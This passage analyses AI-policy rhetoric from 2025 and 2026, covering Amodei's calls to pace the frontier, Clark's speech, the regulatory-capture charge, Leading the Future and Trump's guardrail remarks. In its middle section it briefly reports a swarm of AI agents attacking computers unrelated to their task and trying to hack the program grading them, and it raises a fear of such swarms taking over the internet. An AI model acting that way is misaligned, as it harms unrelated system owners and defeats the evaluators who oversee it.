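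Some people on the safety side doubt the optimism rather than the fear. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential, and that he asserts a good outcome without arguing for it. But Amodei had argued for the benefits at length in 2024, and his interest in them is personal. He writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

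#### A speech and an attack

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the company's critics better material in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech to a conference in Berkeley. He compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair, but Clark said AI is "a real and mysterious creature". He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI was beginning to help design its successors.

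Clark also called himself a "true technology optimist", meaning that he expected AI to become extremely powerful. Most people take an optimist to be someone who expects things to turn out well, so this could easily have been an equivocation. But Clark defined the term, and said separately that he was optimistic about making AI work for people, though success wasn't certain.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded on X. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory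 capture"*).

A week later, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril", and strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. Three months after that, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he tried to "jolt people awake" to the danger of AI.

These events come in the order that would support a motte-and-bailey charge: an alarming claim, a challenge, a reassuring reply, and then alarm again. But Amodei retracted nothing in his reply. He promised honesty about risks as well as benefits, and he stood by his company's support for SB 53, a California law that makes large developers disclose their safety practices. Clark's speech had called for the public to force companies to share data about jobs, mental health and badly behaved models, and it had not asked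 for a halt either. Anthropic changed its tone under pressure but kept its policy, as most companies that have to deal with a government would.

#### From untenable to necessary

In January Amodei had said there was "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be needed, but that he would support it only given "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". In the meantime he favoured limited rules.

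By June, Amodei wanted stronger measures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the hacking abilities of his company's model Claude Mythos Preview had made the risks undeniable. He asked for mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models, and warned that even stronger measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon".

Amodei gave two reasons for going further in September. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

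The swarm was the kind of concrete evidence he had asked for. The faster progress was less surprising, since he had written in January that AI was already speeding up its own development and that this would "accelerate rapidly". A critic can reasonably say that he should have seen this half of his case for slowing down when he called a slowdown untenable.

He has not fully answered his own January argument. He said then that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies slowed down, and that nobody could make them stop. Evidence that AI is dangerous makes a slowdown more desirable, but doesn't make other countries more likely to join one.

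Amodei could reply that he already allowed for a "slight moderation" in January. Export controls on chips would hold authoritarian countries back, and democracies could spend the time gained on safety. His September plan develops this idea, and he said that pacing did not mean halting. But he hoped slowing down would buy an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities. In January he had thought very powerful AI might be only one to two years away, so the slowdown could roughly double the wait, which is hard to call slight.

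Amodei has been more consistent about pausing. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. In November 2026, he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He also proposed in that essay laws with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Critics who say he wants to stop AI are wrong, at least about what he has asked for.

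His exception for AI is fairly principled. In the June essay he asked for strict rules on frontier models because AI brings dangers that nobody has experience handling. He also asked for faster approval of the medicines that AI helps to discover, because drug regulators may struggle to keep up with a flood of good treatments. Looser rules for medicine would also bring AI companies more customers, but he was already complaining in 2024 that unnecessary bureaucracy slows clinical trials.

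#### The leader who wants to slow down

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone suits whoever is ahead. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture in August 2026. He says Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

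There is good evidence that Amodei believes in the danger. Alexander documents that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he worried publicly about an arms race and hoped that AI developers would cooperate. Anthropic didn't exist yet, so he can't have invented these fears to protect it.

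That history doesn't show that Amodei's plan is free of self-interest, since a person can sincerely fear a disaster and still prefer the remedy that suits his business. Amodei admits part of the problem when he writes that his strategy of setting a good example works better if Anthropic leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic has accepted one part of the plan without waiting for its rivals, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The company loses some privacy this way, which shows that it will accept scrutiny but not that it would give up its lead. Until it says how much it would slow down, and on what terms, nobody can tell how far Amodei's wish to slow down applies to his own company.

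### Leading the Future and President Trump

Accelerationists can face the same charge. Their modest claim is that they oppose only bad rules and would welcome sensible ones, and their bold claim is that nobody should regulate AI. A critic who makes this charge must allow them the same excuses as safety advocates.

Leading the Future is a political group that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its first backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The group said it wanted a national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. That November it announced its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that required the largest developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents.

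Someone can consistently want national rules and oppose state ones, because fifty different laws could be a real burden. The argument also predates the group. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it said the issue belonged to Congress. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally act, but pointed out that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and that the company had repeatedly promised to run the safety tests the bill required. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* noted that many other opponents had raised safety concerns themselves.

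The phrase "national framework" can mean a federal law with duties like those in the RAISE Act, or a federal law that cancels state rules and puts little in their place. If Leading the Future wins support by suggesting the first while working for the second, it is equivocating. It could clear itself by naming the duties it wants Congress to impose and spending money on candidates who support them. Its campaign against Bores shows that it disliked his bill, which doesn't prove that it dislikes all rules.

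The conduct of one of Leading the Future's funders gives some reason for suspicion, because people who object only to bad rules have no need to misdescribe them. During the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill covered anyone who altered a model, however little they spent, which Brookings calls a misreading. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software, although perjury, the crime in question, requires a deliberate lie. But Leading the Future did not exist at the time, and a donor's mistakes in 2024 are weak evidence about the group's aims.

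Leading the Future was also among the accounts Johnston found promoting the September 2026 backlash. One argument in that backlash was that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. That would be hard to reconcile with a call for a national framework, but his summary doesn't show whether the group made the argument.

Brockman is a harder case, because he helped fund a group that attacked the sponsor of a safety law and then, in November 2026, joined Sam Altman in proposing limits on how capable AI may become. He might have changed his mind in between, as Amodei did. He might also have wanted limits on every company and thought a New York law was a poor way to get them. A critic who accepts these explanations from Amodei should accept them from Brockman too, at least until one of them acts against a limit he says he wants.

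In early November, Reuters quoted President Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Both can be true if the guardrails are light or voluntary, and his record suggests he means that kind. In September he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it recommended outside evaluators like the ones he had proposed. On 3 December the White House said six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These are real guardrails, but a company that broke its commitments would face no penalty under the accord.

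Most people who hear a president accept guardrails on AI probably imagine rules that companies have to obey. If Trump knows this and relies on it, he is equivocating much like an advocate who uses "safety" to mean testing and later to mean a halt. But he may be speaking loosely, as he often does, and he stated his condition about China at the time.

The longer sequence looks more like a motte-and-bailey. In September, when public concern about AI had risen sharply, Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". He signed the accord later that month and spoke favorably of guardrails in early November. He then told other governments in a speech that he opposed robust regulation. But he has kept to the milder position in practice, since the deadlines for the companies came two weeks after that speech. He could also believe that AI will never take over the world and still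 want protection against hackers.

Nobody can tell from these statements whether Trump sincerely wants guardrails. The accord will give better evidence in January 2027, when minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due. If a company ignores them and the White House does nothing, his critics will have a much stronger case than two remarks give them.
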